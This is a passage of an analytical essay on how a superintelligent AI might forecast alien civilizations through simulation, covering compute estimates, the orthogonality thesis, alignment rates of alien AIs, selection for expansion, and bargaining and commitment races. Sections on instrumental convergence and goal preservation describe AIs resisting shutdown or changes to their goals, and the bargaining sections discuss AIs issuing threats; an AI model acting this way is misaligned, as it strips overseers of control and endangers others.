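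A superintelligence might solve the problem by changing the training text. It could let an alien species evolve in a few compute-intensive simulations, collect what the simulated aliens wrote and said, and use that to train language models that need less compute. The models would then reflect the simulated species' assumptions, so their accuracy would depend on the accuracy of the original simulations.

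### What the published estimates count

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, estimated that simulating one human brain takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations (single steps of arithmetic or logic) a second, and that simulating every human mind that has ever existed would take roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations in total. The total looks a little low, since 100 billion people who each lived for 50 years would need more than ten times as many, but Bostrom notes that an error of several powers of ten would not affect his argument. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, so it would finish the simulation in about a millionth of a second.

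This estimate assumes that simulating the environment adds almost no computation. Bostrom's simulators only need to keep the simulated people from noticing anything odd, so they can omit the fine structure of the Earth's interior, simulate distant stars in little detail, and fill in microscopic details when someone looks through a microscope. The forecasting AI has to meet a stricter standard, because things nobody notices can change history. Nobody in the fourteenth century could see the bacterium that caused the Black Death, but a simulation without it would get the history of Europe badly wrong.

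Bostrom's figure also starts with humans as they are. The lowest estimate for evolution from scratch comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. One of her six guides to how much computation such an AI would need was the computation that evolution has performed since the first neurons, as Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes her reasoning. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, together performing 10²⁵ operations a second. Over a billion years, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ operations.

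Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, counted neurons instead. They multiplied 10¹⁹ insects by the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, then by ten to include all other animals, to get 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating one second of a neuron's activity takes about 1,000 operations with a very simple model, 1.2 million with a realistic model of its electrical behaviour, and 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that if the model also divides the neuron into many compartments.

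Their published result, 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, is the speed in operations per second that a computer would need to simulate a billion years in one year, not the total number of operations. The lower end seems to be a mistake, since the least demanding models they mention would need about 10³⁴. The table converts their figures into total operations for a whole run and compares them with the other estimates.

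| What the estimate counts | Operations per run | Time at 10⁴² operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: all human minds so far | 10³³ to 10³⁶ | A millionth of a second or less |
| Cotra: nervous systems for a billion years, mostly worm-sized | 10⁴¹ | A tenth of a second |
| Shulman and Bostrom: 10²⁵ simple neurons for a billion years | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 5 minutes |
| The same with realistic electrical behaviour | 4 × 10⁴⁷ | 4 days |
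| The same with the most detailed neurons | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 100 years |

At Cotra's figure, the planet-sized computer would finish a million runs in about 28 hours. It would need ten years to do them with simple neurons, and 100 million years with the most detailed ones.

Starting the simulation late takes much less computation. If a run covers 150 years and an average of 5 billion people, and simulating each brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run takes about 2 × 10³⁴ operations. The AI could run about four million such histories with the computation needed for one that takes 10⁴¹ operations, and more with a tree search.

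None of these totals includes the microbes that lived before the first neurons. Shulman and Bostrom cite a figure of 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells alive today. If there were always that many, simulating each cell with one operation per second for three billion years would add about 5 × 10⁴⁷ operations, five million times Cotra's total. Each total also covers only one run of evolution, which may not produce a civilization. If one run in a million did, a thousand civilizations would take a billion runs, or about three years of computing even at Cotra's total.

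### When the environment is not free

Sempere objects that Cotra's estimate omits the computing needed to simulate the animals' environment. If the AI divides the oceans, about 10¹⁸ cubic metres of water, into cubes one metre wide and uses 100 operations a second on each, it needs roughly 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about one hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁵ needed for nervous systems.

Halving the width of the cubes multiplies the computation needed by sixteen. There are eight times as many cubes, and the AI must update each one twice as often because water and heat cross a smaller cube sooner.

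| Width of each cube | Operations per run | Time for one run | Time for a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 10⁴¹, nearly all for nervous systems | 0.1 seconds | 28 hours |
| 1 centimetre | 10⁴⁴ | 100 seconds | 3 years |
| 1 millimetre | 10⁴⁸ | 12 days | 32,000 years |
| 1 micrometre, about the size of a bacterium | 10⁶⁰ | 32 billion years | 32 million billion years |

Simulating every molecule is infeasible. The oceans contain about 10⁴⁷ atoms, and molecular simulations typically update each atom's position about 10¹⁵ times per simulated second. Even if updating one atom took a single operation, one run would last about two billion billion times the age of the universe.

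An AI would use a less wasteful grid, for example by simulating the water around an animal finely and the deep ocean coarsely. It could also run the millimetre version on a thousand planet-sized computers and finish in 32 years. Shulman and Bostrom argue that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably produce intelligence more efficiently than a copy of nature. They think that avoiding natural selection's inefficiencies could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, but say they have no good basis for choosing among these figures.

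Their argument is about engineers who want an intelligent program and don't mind where it comes from. A forecaster can use only some of the same shortcuts. It can skip mutations that are always lethal, because the animals that carry them leave no descendants. But if it gives animals a smooth series of intelligence tests, the resulting civilizations will have evolved under conditions that no real planet offers, and their values may differ as a result. Parasites, short lives and hunger slow the evolution of intelligence, but they may also affect how a species treats strangers.

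### Noise and bias

The results of a simulation can be wrong in two ways. Noise is random error, which comes from having a limited number of runs, and bias is the error that all the runs share. For N independent runs, the expected squared error of an average is

bias² + (variance of a single run ÷ N).

Running the simulation more times reduces sampling error but not the model's bias. Suppose 20 per cent of real civilizations attack weaker neighbours, but 30 per cent of simulated civilizations do so in a coarse model. After 100 runs, the estimate will typically be within 5 percentage points of 30 per cent. After a million runs, it will typically be within 0.05 points of 30 per cent, which is still 10 points too high.

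If an accurate model takes 10,000 times as much computing as a coarse one, the AI can do 100 accurate runs or a million coarse runs with the same computing. The average of the 100 accurate runs has a typical random error of 4 points, so they are clearly the better choice. If the coarse model's bias were only 2 points, the million coarse runs would be better. The AI should therefore use a coarse model when that model's bias is smaller than the random error of the accurate runs it could do with the same computing, but it needs some accurate runs to estimate the bias.

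### Whether averages need less detail

Coarse models might be enough for the AI, because it wants statistics about many civilizations, not predictions about any particular one. Climate science offers some support for this. A fairly simple model can predict that January in Europe will be colder than July, even though nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next year. The details that decide one day's weather mostly cancel out over many days.

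This works only if the omitted details push different histories in different directions. A king's death at 40 instead of 60 may start a war in one simulated history and prevent one in another, so the AI can safely leave the length of each reign to chance. But if the AI leaves out infectious disease, every simulated society will find it easier to live in crowded cities, so the errors will not cancel out.

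Details of how civilizations think can have the same effect. In Kuusela and Roy's model, a strong civilization with scruples sometimes attacks if it reasons at level 1 but never does if it reasons at level 2. An AI that simulated only level 1 reasoning to save computation would overestimate the danger from every such civilization.

Rare outcomes are also sensitive to detail. A model might get the average level of hostility right but make civilizations too similar, perhaps because it omits unusual religions or unstable rulers. It would then miss the few extremely aggressive civilizations, which the AI most needs to know about when it decides how many resources to devote to defence.

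The claim is therefore only partly true. An AI that works with statistics doesn't have to reproduce the accidents of any particular history, so it needs much less computing. But it still has to represent, at least roughly, every process that affects many histories in the same direction, and it may not know in advance which processes those are.

### Checking the coarse runs

The AI could look for missing processes by adding detail in stages. If the rate of attacks is 30 per cent with a coarse model, 24 per cent with a finer one and 23 per cent with one finer still, the result seems to be converging. But the models could converge on the wrong rate if disease matters and none of them is fine enough to include it.

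The AI could also start coarse and detailed runs from the same conditions and use the difference in their results as a correction. Suppose a million coarse runs give an attack rate of 30 per cent, and the AI repeats 200 of them in detail. In 20 of these, only the coarse version ends in an attack, and in 2 only the detailed version does. The coarse estimate is therefore about 9 percentage points too high, and the corrected rate is 21 per cent. The typical error is about 2.3 points, compared with 2.9 if the AI had used the 200 detailed runs alone.

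That is a modest gain, equivalent to about 125 extra detailed runs, and it depends on how often the two versions agree. They might agree often over a few decades, but over a billion years small differences would grow until the two histories had little in common. The AI would then have to compare overall rates without the benefit of pairing. The method should therefore help most in runs that start late.

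Earth's record provides an independent check on a simulation, but an unrealistic simulation can still pass an easy test. Xue and colleagues found that production in CosmoAgent followed a curve similar to the historical growth of gross domestic product. Because they had designed the system to make resources grow exponentially, the similarity shows little about how civilizations treat one another.

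The timing of wars is only a slightly better test. Kuusela and Roy note that human wars begin at random, at a roughly constant rate, and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution. In their model, the lengths of unbroken runs of attacks follow a geometric distribution, the closest equivalent for events counted in steps. But any process with a constant chance of stopping, such as tossing a coin until it comes up tails, gives the same pattern.

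A harder test would use facts that the AI had not built into the model. The AI could adjust a simulation to match how students in industrial countries play the ultimatum game, then see whether the simulation also predicts the low offers of the Machiguenga and the high ones of the Lamalera from the way each people lives. It could start runs with early humans and check how often and how soon they take up farming, which began separately in several parts of the world. It could also predict how crows, ants or chimpanzees share food and treat outsiders, to test whether a method works for other species.

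Language models complicate these tests because their training data includes the outcomes. If a language model plays the governments of Europe in 1914 and a war breaks out, it may be reproducing accounts of the First World War. The AI would have to train a model only on texts written before the events to be predicted, or test it on events that nobody had written about.

Even if a simulation passed every test, its final stage, in which a species builds a superintelligence, would remain unchecked. Earth's record covers evolution, wars and trade, but nobody has yet seen this last step, so the AI could compare it with at most one real example, its own origin.

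## Getting from an evolved species to the AI it builds

Any alien the forecasting AI meets will probably be a machine, so even an accurate simulation of the species that built it may not predict its goals. The machine will share its makers' goals only if they succeeded in aligning it.

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, estimated whether biological or artificial intelligence is more common. Like Sandberg and colleagues, he multiplied factors drawn at random from plausible ranges, including how long a civilization lasts. He did this 100,000 times for both kinds of intelligence. In his main case, many species never build an AI, but a typical AI lasts a million years and a typical biological civilization only a thousand. Artificial intelligence dominated 48 per cent of the simulated galaxies, biological intelligence dominated 16 per cent, and the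 rest were empty.

Much of that lead comes from how De Visscher counted galaxies that contained both kinds. He assigned them all to the AIs because he assumed that AIs spread faster. When he gave biological civilizations the same lifetimes as AIs, they became about a hundred times as numerous, and the AIs still led by 48 per cent to 29. This rule suits the forecasting AI, which will mostly meet whoever spread fastest, but the AIs' faster spread is an assumption of the simulations, not a finding.

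### How far the orthogonality thesis cuts the link

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the standard reason for doubting that an AI will resemble its makers. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A search for the best plan works the same way whatever the goal, so a superintelligence could devote itself to calculating digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on an island. Even if some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent might plan very well without understanding them.

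Bostrom points out that an AI can be less like humans than an alien is. An evolved alien would plausibly care about food, injury and offspring, and a social one might also resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of this. So if a species evolved a sense of fair shares, that sense could disappear when its machines take over.

However, the thesis is about which minds are possible, while a forecast depends on which are common. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both in theory and as physical machines, but this doesn't tell us how often anyone builds one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the thesis as the claim that training a very capable AI does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal.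 The AI's goals could still correlate strongly with its builders' goals, just as children usually speak their parents' language although nothing guarantees that they will.

The strength of the correlation determines how much the forecasting AI can learn by studying species. Suppose, for example, that 30 per cent of AIs keep their makers' values, and that 80 per cent of those AIs insist on equal splits when they bargain, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. The overall share that insists on equal splits is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38 per cent. A forecaster who studied only the species and assumed that every AI keeps its makers' values would have predicted 80 per cent.

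Suppose also that four species in five insist on equal splits, and that an AI with its makers' values always does the same. If the forecasting AI learned that a neighbour's makers insisted on equal splits, it should raise its estimate of the chance that the neighbour does too from 38 to 44 per cent. If it learned that they did not, it should lower the estimate to 14 per cent. Perfect knowledge of the makers therefore shifts the forecast by at most 30 percentage points, the percentage of AIs that keep their makers' values.

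### What an AI could inherit

The example treats alignment as all or nothing, but makers might partly succeed. An AI could keep its makers' reluctance to kill but lose their sense of fairness, or keep their values only in situations the makers tested. The forecasting AI would then need a separate estimate for each trait it is trying to predict.

Copying a brain would create the closest link between a species and its AI. Bostrom notes that an AI made from a detailed scan of a human brain might inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later upgrades could corrupt them. In *Alien Minds*, the philosopher Susan Schneider expects "biologically inspired superintelligences" to be common among alien AIs, because reverse-engineering a brain is probably a quick way to build a mind. She thinks that knowing how a species' brain works would offer clues to how its machines think. But humans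 have so far made their most capable AIs by training them on text and other data, without first working out how the brain works.

A species might also pass its values to its AI through text. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models absorb human values as well as knowledge from their training text. A model given the words "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong", because human authors would. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. If he is right, an alien AI trained on its makers' archives would absorb the values in them.

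Heylighen also argues more generally that an intelligence without built-in values to direct its attention could not function. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would face some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, far too many to examine. Real situations offer even more possibilities, so any intelligent agent needs a sense of what is relevant. Living things get this sense from their values, for example when pain directs attention to an injury.

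The chess example counts against the wider conclusion. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining every sequence of moves, and what they treat as relevant depends only on winning. An intelligent agent needs to filter for what matters to its goal, but the goal doesn't have to be one its makers would recognize. The point about training text is more convincing, although it applies only to AIs trained on their makers' text. Even then, archives contain treachery as well as condemnations of it, and they record what a species says about itself more reliably than what it does. An AI trained on them might learn the rules for sharing that its makers professed rather than the ones they followed. The forecasting AI could check this by training simulated AIs on the archives of simulated species and comparing how the AIs and the species bargain.

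According to Heylighen, language models also lack any drive of their own. An organism must constantly keep itself alive, and natural selection has made it compete for resources. Developers select AIs for their usefulness, so he sees no reason for them to want to dominate anyone. If this were also true of alien AIs, their makers would still be in charge, and studying the species would be more useful. But an AI could seek survival and resources without such a drive, because they are useful for almost any goal, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Heylighen replies that no agent could compute all the consequences this reasoning requires, but an agent doesn't have to compute them all to see that it can't finish a task once it is switched off.

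Engineering pressures would make AIs more predictable without making them more like their makers. Every species presumably wants useful, efficient machines, and every superintelligence has reasons to gather resources and protect itself. These pressures make AIs from different species resemble one another, so the forecasting AI could study the pressures by simulating any species or by examining itself.

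### Whose values the AI keeps

If an AI keeps its makers' values, those values may differ a good deal from the values of the rest of the species. In a 2025 review of what influences alien civilizations, Maxime Riché called the people whose values matter here the "shapers". He defined them as the smallest group whose traits would give 80 per cent of the predictive power available from studying the whole civilization. He suggested that on Earth they might be the ten people with the most influence over AI if control is centralized, or the top 10,000 if it is not.

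Riché argues that shapers on different planets are more alike than the range of possible aliens would suggest, because they have won a series of races in which the winner takes almost everything. Life based on carbon and water probably reaches space sooner and more often than any other kind, so it claims most of the territory. Among planets, those too small lose their atmospheres, and those too large may have violent storms. Later races are between species on a planet, then regions, states, companies and finally individuals.

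Riché lists filters that would eliminate more civilizations, including nuclear war, engineered diseases, exhausted resources and a gradual loss of interest in science. Most of these filters remove civilizations that are bad at cooperating or that spend a long time with the means to destroy themselves. He adds that some social problems are the same on every planet. Any large project attracts free-riders, for instance, so societies that punish free-riding should do better.

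Riché's review omits the arguments against similarity and does not estimate how strong each race or filter is. The early races are the most believable because they depend on physics and chemistry, but we can infer little about values from them. We can infer more from the later ones, but his portrait of the winners resembles today's technology industry, with wealthy, competitive people from prestigious universities working in companies that measure everything. Other civilizations may not look like this in their last stage. Many of the winners' traits are also skills, which are compatible with almost any goal.

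If the idea of shapers is even roughly right, the forecasting AI would need to work out who gains control of the first superintelligence and how they differ from everyone else, rather than model a species by its average member. For example, those who win contests for power might be less attached to equal shares than those they beat.

### Selection for expansion

The civilizations that the forecasting AI meets are not a random sample of all civilizations. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), Buhler argues that civilizations whose values lead them to expand more will hold more territory. For example, an agent that values spreading for its own sake should colonize more than one that dislikes "space pollution".

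Buhler distinguishes selection between civilizations from selection within one. Within a civilization, groups that care more about expansion gain more resources, and the colonists at the frontier come to value whatever keeps them there, an idea he takes from a 1998 essay by Hanson. Selection within a civilization can continue as long as values can change. If an early superintelligence fixes a civilization's values permanently, only selection between civilizations remains. Buhler thinks selection within a civilization would be much stronger where it can operate, because values have more room to compete.

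Buhler calls the thesis trivially true but is unsure how large the effect is. The main objection is that agents with almost any values have a reason to expand. He cites Carl Shulman's argument that agents who want to create many happy lives would colonize almost as eagerly as "locusts" who want only to spread, because they could claim territory first and use it for happy lives later. If most values lead agents to compete for territory, the winners' values will be nearly as varied as those of all the competitors.

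One commenter on the post thought the effect was extremely weak between civilizations and fairly weak within them. The commenter said that the people competing for control of advanced AI on Earth seem more eager to expand than average, but not drastically. Buhler replied that the race to settle space has not begun. Once it has, he expects that those who want to expand only if they can do it safely will fall behind those who want to expand regardless of the consequences.

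Another commenter noted that if travel near the speed of light is easy, even slightly expansionist civilizations will spread about as fast as the most fanatical. If nothing blocks either civilization, the volume each fills grows with the cube of its speed, so filling twice the volume in the same time requires expanding about 26 per cent faster. A civilization expanding at 63 per cent of the speed of light would fill twice the volume of one expanding at half the speed of light. No civilization could fill twice the volume of one expanding at 80 per cent, because it would have to exceed the speed of light. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent would add less than 3 per cent to the volume. Caution before launch also puts a civilization at little disadvantage, since contact is so far off.

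Selection should act much more strongly on whether a civilization expands at all. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) proposes that very old AIs have evolved morally and choose not to colonize everything, based on the absence of any visible galaxy-wide civilization. We would also see none if the universe were empty, so the absence is weak evidence about AIs' morals. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that biological motives will become largely irrelevant once a civilization is no longer biological. Even if one of these reasons keeps most AIs at home, the forecasting AI's neighbours will be the ones that expanded.

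In the invented example, suppose each AI that lost its makers' values occupies twice the volume of one that kept them, perhaps because the latter leaves half the galaxies it reaches untouched. The share of neighbours that insist on equal splits, weighted by volume, is then (0.3 × 0.8 + 1.4 × 0.2) ÷ 1.7, or about 31 per cent instead of 38. AIs with their makers' values now account for about 18 per cent of the occupied volume, so knowledge of the makers is also less useful.

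### Barkow and Hanson on very old civilizations

Selection within a civilization might continue for millions of years and erase its ancestors' traits. Robin Hanson and the anthropologist Jerome Barkow disagreed about this in 2014 in Cato Unbound, an online journal of debate.

Barkow (2014), in *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology*, tried to infer how aliens might think from how their ancestors lived. If rival bands of the same species killed one another, as human ancestors probably did, the survivors would tend to favour their own group. Humans contacting such a species should stress their friendliness. If the main enemy was another intelligent species, the survivors might be automatically hostile to all other intelligent species and regard peace with them as insane. If the young hatched and grew up alone, and no one knew whose they were, adults would have no reason to pass wealth to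 their own offspring. Barkow doubted that such a species could develop hereditary classes.

Hanson replied, also in Cato Unbound, that this might work for aliens a thousand years ahead of humans, but that they are far more likely to be millions or billions of years ahead. By then, he argued, their later environment would have influenced them much more than their original one. Since physics is the same everywhere, very old aliens should be similar in many ways. He expects them to be patient, to design their descendants deliberately, and to be friendly or hostile depending on which serves their goals.

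In Cato Unbound's *Evolution Won't Go Away* (2014), Barkow objected that species change through selection, not merely with time, and cited sharks, which have been around for 450 million years. A species with advanced technology can adapt its environment to itself, and he saw no reason why it would choose to make its children alien to it. He added that an old species would not necessarily be reasonable, since ancient xenophobes might have become very efficient at extermination. He admitted that he didn't know what would happen with self-aware machines that had goals of their own.

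Hanson (2014), in *Selection Is Coming*, argued that new technology is a new environment, in which creatures that are better at using it to survive and reproduce will replace the others. Only very broad and strong coordination could stop this. Partial control would only change which traits selection favours. Under a world government elected by majority vote, for example, selection would favour whoever was best at winning majorities. Hanson accepted that a civilization might take complete control of its own evolution and keep its early character forever, but he guessed that this would happen only after a lot of change.

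A superintelligence might achieve that control much sooner than Hanson expected. Bostrom points out that an agent is more likely to achieve its goals if its future self still has them, so it has a reason to prevent them from changing. Unlike animals, software can also make exact copies of itself. If a species builds a superintelligence within a few centuries of industrializing, and that AI takes control, selection has little time to change the species before then. The AI's goals could then last for a billion years. They would be close to its makers' goals only if the makers had aligned it, so Barkow's method would work for some civilizations and fail completely for others.

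Keeping the goals fixed might be hard. An expanding AI would have to keep the same goals in billions of copies, across distances that signals take millions of years to cross, and any copies that drifted towards faster expansion would take a growing share of the territory. If AIs usually fail to keep their goals fixed, Hanson's forecasts are the better guide, and the forecasting AI could make many of them from theory, without simulating any species.

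### Soares's comparison of humans, aliens and AIs

In 2022 Nate Soares compared how good the future would be if humans, aliens or misaligned AIs controlled it. He called his probabilities very rough and expected some to be inconsistent. They are still useful here because few others have given numerical estimates of how often alien species align their AIs.

Soares guessed that one in three technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroys itself with misaligned AI. He said he had little argument for this, only a sense that alignment is "hard but not that hard". Some species might be smarter than humans or better at coordinating when they become able to build advanced AI. A species with a hive mind, for example, would not have to rush, because it would have no rivals on its own planet.

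He also considered a case in which humanity never built superintelligence. He gave humanity a 50 per cent chance of losing control of its part of the universe to evolved aliens, a 30 per cent chance of losing it to misaligned AIs that aliens had built, and a 20 per cent chance of keeping it. He combined these chances with his views of what each party would do, and got roughly 39 per cent for a future that was at least "pretty good", 58 per cent for one he called "meh" and 3 per cent for a mild dystopia.

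Soares expects evolved aliens to produce better futures than misaligned AIs would, because the aliens' values were formed by processes similar to those that formed ours. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, whereas AI developers reward success at chosen tasks, and he thinks the values these processes produce will seldom overlap. He doubts that making AIs compete to reproduce would help, because their internal structure would still be nothing like a brain. He also expects very few misaligned AIs to be conscious, which in his view makes a universe full of them less valuable.

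Soares does not assume that evolved aliens would be kind. He suggests that humans came to care about strangers through an unusual combination of circumstances: their success depended on more people than their close relatives, they could not calculate what each kindness would gain them, and they developed technology before natural selection could narrow their sympathies again. He guesses that many aliens would trade grudgingly with humans but kill them if humans were weak enough, and that fewer would be friendly.

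Heylighen and Soares disagree mainly about how much of a species gets into its AI during training. Soares was thinking of AIs that developers reward for doing well at tasks that require intelligence. Heylighen was thinking of language models, which first learn from a huge amount of human writing and can pick up human values from it, a possibility that Soares's comparison leaves out. But developers also train language models by rewarding their answers, and the more of that training they do, the more Soares's concern applies. A history run would need to reproduce the balance between the two kinds of training, which probably differs between species and between companies.

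In the invented example, raising the alignment success rate from 30 per cent to Soares's two thirds increases the share of AIs that insist on equal splits from 38 to 60 per cent. Knowing about a neighbour's makers would then shift the forecast by 67 percentage points instead of 30. The success rate therefore affects both the forecast and the value of simulating species. The forecasting AI has only one real case to estimate that rate from. If it started by treating every success rate as equally likely and updated only on its own makers' failure, it would give the next species a one in three chance of succeeding.

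## Using the forecast to bargain, and the dangers of modelling a rival

When two expanding civilizations meet, they must settle who gets the galaxies between them, by agreement or by force. To prepare, the forecasting AI needs to estimate what its neighbour will demand, what it would accept, and what it will do if talks fail. A civilization that demands four fifths of a region may accept half, so a forecast of its opening demand alone would make it look more stubborn than it is. A neighbour that would walk away from failed talks is much less dangerous to offend than one that would attack.

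### What the two sides could agree on

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for what two parties should agree on. Let u₁ and u₂ be the value each party puts on an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ the value of its fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that makes

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

as large as possible, counting only agreements that leave neither party worse off than its fallback. Nash proved that no other rule meets four conditions. No alternative may make one party better off without hurting the other. Parties in identical positions must do equally well. The units in which we measure each party's satisfaction must not matter, and neither must the removal of options that the parties would not have chosen anyway.

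Suppose both sides want as much of a region as they can get, and neither gets any of it without an agreement. The formula then gives each side half. If instead the AI could hold 30 per cent of the region by itself and the neighbour 10 per cent, each side gets its fallback plus half of the remaining 60 per cent, so the AI gets 60 per cent and the neighbour 40. A mistake about the fallback can therefore make the talks fail. If the neighbour could actually hold 30 per cent too, it would expect an equal split, while the AI would still ask for 60 per cent.

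Knowing the neighbour's values can help both sides. Suppose they dispute a region of 90 galaxies, 10 of which contain living planets. The AI wants raw material and values all 90 equally, but the neighbour cares only about the 10 with life. If they divided both kinds of galaxy equally, the AI would get 45 galaxies and the neighbour would get only 5 of the 10 it wants. The Nash solution gives the neighbour all 10 and the AI the other 80. An AI that assumed its neighbour wanted raw material too might never think of offering this.

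### What to demand from an unknown neighbour

Nash's formula assumes that both sides' values and fallbacks are known and that the two sides will reach an agreement. The AI may have to decide what to demand without knowing whether its neighbour will refuse.

In the previous section's invented example, some AIs insist on an equal split. Suppose that these refuse anything less than half, that all others accept as little as a fifth, and that the forecasting AI makes one demand, which the neighbour accepts or refuses. Only demands for 0.5 or 0.8 of the total make sense. Every neighbour accepts a demand for 0.5, but only those that accept a fifth agree to 0.8. If the AI demanded something in between, the same neighbours would refuse as at 0.8, and it would get less from the rest.

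If a share q of neighbours insists on half, demanding 0.8 yields 0.8 × (1 − q) on average, which is more than 0.5 when q is below 37.5 per cent. Counting each AI once gave a share of 38 per cent. Demanding 0.8 would then yield 0.496, so the forecasting AI should demand half. Weighting the AIs by the volume they occupy gave 31 per cent, so the AI should demand 0.8, which would yield about 0.55. The counting method therefore changes what the AI should demand, although near the threshold the wrong demand lowers its average yield only slightly.

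The calculation assumes that the AI gets nothing if the neighbour refuses. A war could leave the AI much worse off than that, while a peaceful stand-off might leave it with part of the region. If the AI gets w when the neighbour refuses, demanding 0.8 yields 0.8 × (1 − q) + w × q, and the AI should demand half once q exceeds 0.3 ÷ (0.8 − w).

| What the AI gets after a refusal (w) | Demand half if the share insisting on half exceeds | Best demand at 38% | Best demand at 31% |
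|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (it keeps a tenth of the region) | 43% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 (it loses only the deal) | 37.5% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| −0.2 (war destroys a fifth of the region's value) | 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 (war destroys as much as the whole region is worth) | 17% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If war is even moderately damaging, the AI should demand half on either estimate, so it does not need to know which estimate is right. Evidence about a particular neighbour could still change its demand. In the same example, if the neighbour's makers did not insist on equal splits, there is only a 14 per cent chance that the neighbour does. The AI should then demand 0.8, even in the last row of the table.

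### Why knowing more can hurt

In the example, neighbours gain by being firm. An AI that recognizes a firm neighbour demands only 0.5, which leaves the neighbour with 0.5 instead of 0.2. A neighbour that would have settled for 0.2 could also get 0.5 by committing in advance to refuse anything less. But the AI could commit to demanding 0.8, and a neighbour that found out in time would do best to accept 0.2.

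In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) compares the danger to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw away their wheels at the same moment, they crash. In Kokotajlo's account, agents that choose purely by expected consequences are bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and also cowards, because they give in to threats they believe.

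Suppose two sides are dividing a region, and each can either commit to demanding 0.8 of it or wait. If both wait, they split it equally. If only one commits, it gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.2, and if both commit, neither gets anything. Each side therefore does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. If they reason alike and neither can see what the other will do, the only stable policy is for each to commit with a probability of 60 per cent. They then clash in 36 per cent of cases and average 0.32 each, compared with 0.5 if neither could commit. If each side also loses 1 in a clash, they commit only 20 per cent of the time and clash in 4 per cent of cases, but still average only 0.44.

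Accurate simulation makes this worse for the side that does it. Kokotajlo stresses that moving "first" depends on what each side has learned about the other by the time it commits, not on which acts earlier. If the AI simulates its neighbour and finds that the neighbour will never accept less than 0.8, the AI does best to settle for 0.2. A neighbour that expects the AI to run such a simulation therefore has a reason to become that stubborn, which it would not have if the AI could not predict it.

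If both sides simulate each other, each one's model must contain the other's, and so on without end. Each side therefore has to stop somewhere and act on an incomplete prediction. If one side stops early and commits, the other is left to adapt, so each is tempted to commit while it still knows too little, even though both would gain by learning more first.

Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that commit early to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash solution allows. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. In the region of 90 galaxies, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the forecasting AI 81 galaxies and its neighbour 9, which is 90 per cent of what each wants. The Nash solution gives them 80 and 10. If the forecasting AI had committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky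 and its neighbour to Nash, they would go to war over a single galaxy.

One objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare in human society. Kokotajlo answers that people can seldom bind themselves for life, whereas an AI may only need to change its own code, and that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than people are. He also suspects that concern for reputation will restrain AIs less, partly because an AI may not believe that other powerful agents exist who would bully it if it showed weakness. This last point seems less convincing for an AI that expects ten or twenty neighbours, since the others would eventually see the light from a war and learn how it bargains. But the AI must give its probes any permanent commitments before launch, when it hasn't met anyone, and its neighbours must do the same. That is close to a game of chicken in which both drivers throw away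 their steering wheels without looking.

Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is a big one. But he thinks solving bargaining might matter even more than giving AIs the right values, because an AI with good values could end up fighting every agent it encountered that had different ones.

### Ways out of a commitment race

The AI could refuse to simulate its rival until it has made its own commitment. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, proposed that each side do this so that the other gains nothing by being stubborn. The post's author soon found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. Even if the proposal works, it would not stop the two sides from unknowingly making incompatible commitments. The author, more modestly, hopes the method could keep a slight overlap between the two sides' demands from leading to disaster.

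A simple way to limit the damage is to refuse excessive demands only some of the time. Suppose the neighbour thinks 80 galaxies is a fair share for the AI, and the AI demands 81. If the neighbour accepts with a probability of 98 per cent, the AI can expect 79.4 galaxies, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. An honest disagreement of this size about fairness leads to a clash only 2 per cent of the time. The neighbour would refuse larger demands more often. If half of a region is fair and the AI asks for 80 per cent of it, the neighbour can accept 62 per cent of the time and still leave the AI with slightly less than half on average.

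Commitments can also help if they depend on what the other side has committed to. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives an example from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An AI could commit to cooperating if and only if the other player has made the same commitment. Each side must be able to check the other's commitment, for instance by inspecting the instructions of a subordinate AI that cannot depart from them. Two probes could perhaps do this if they met, though their distant owners could not.

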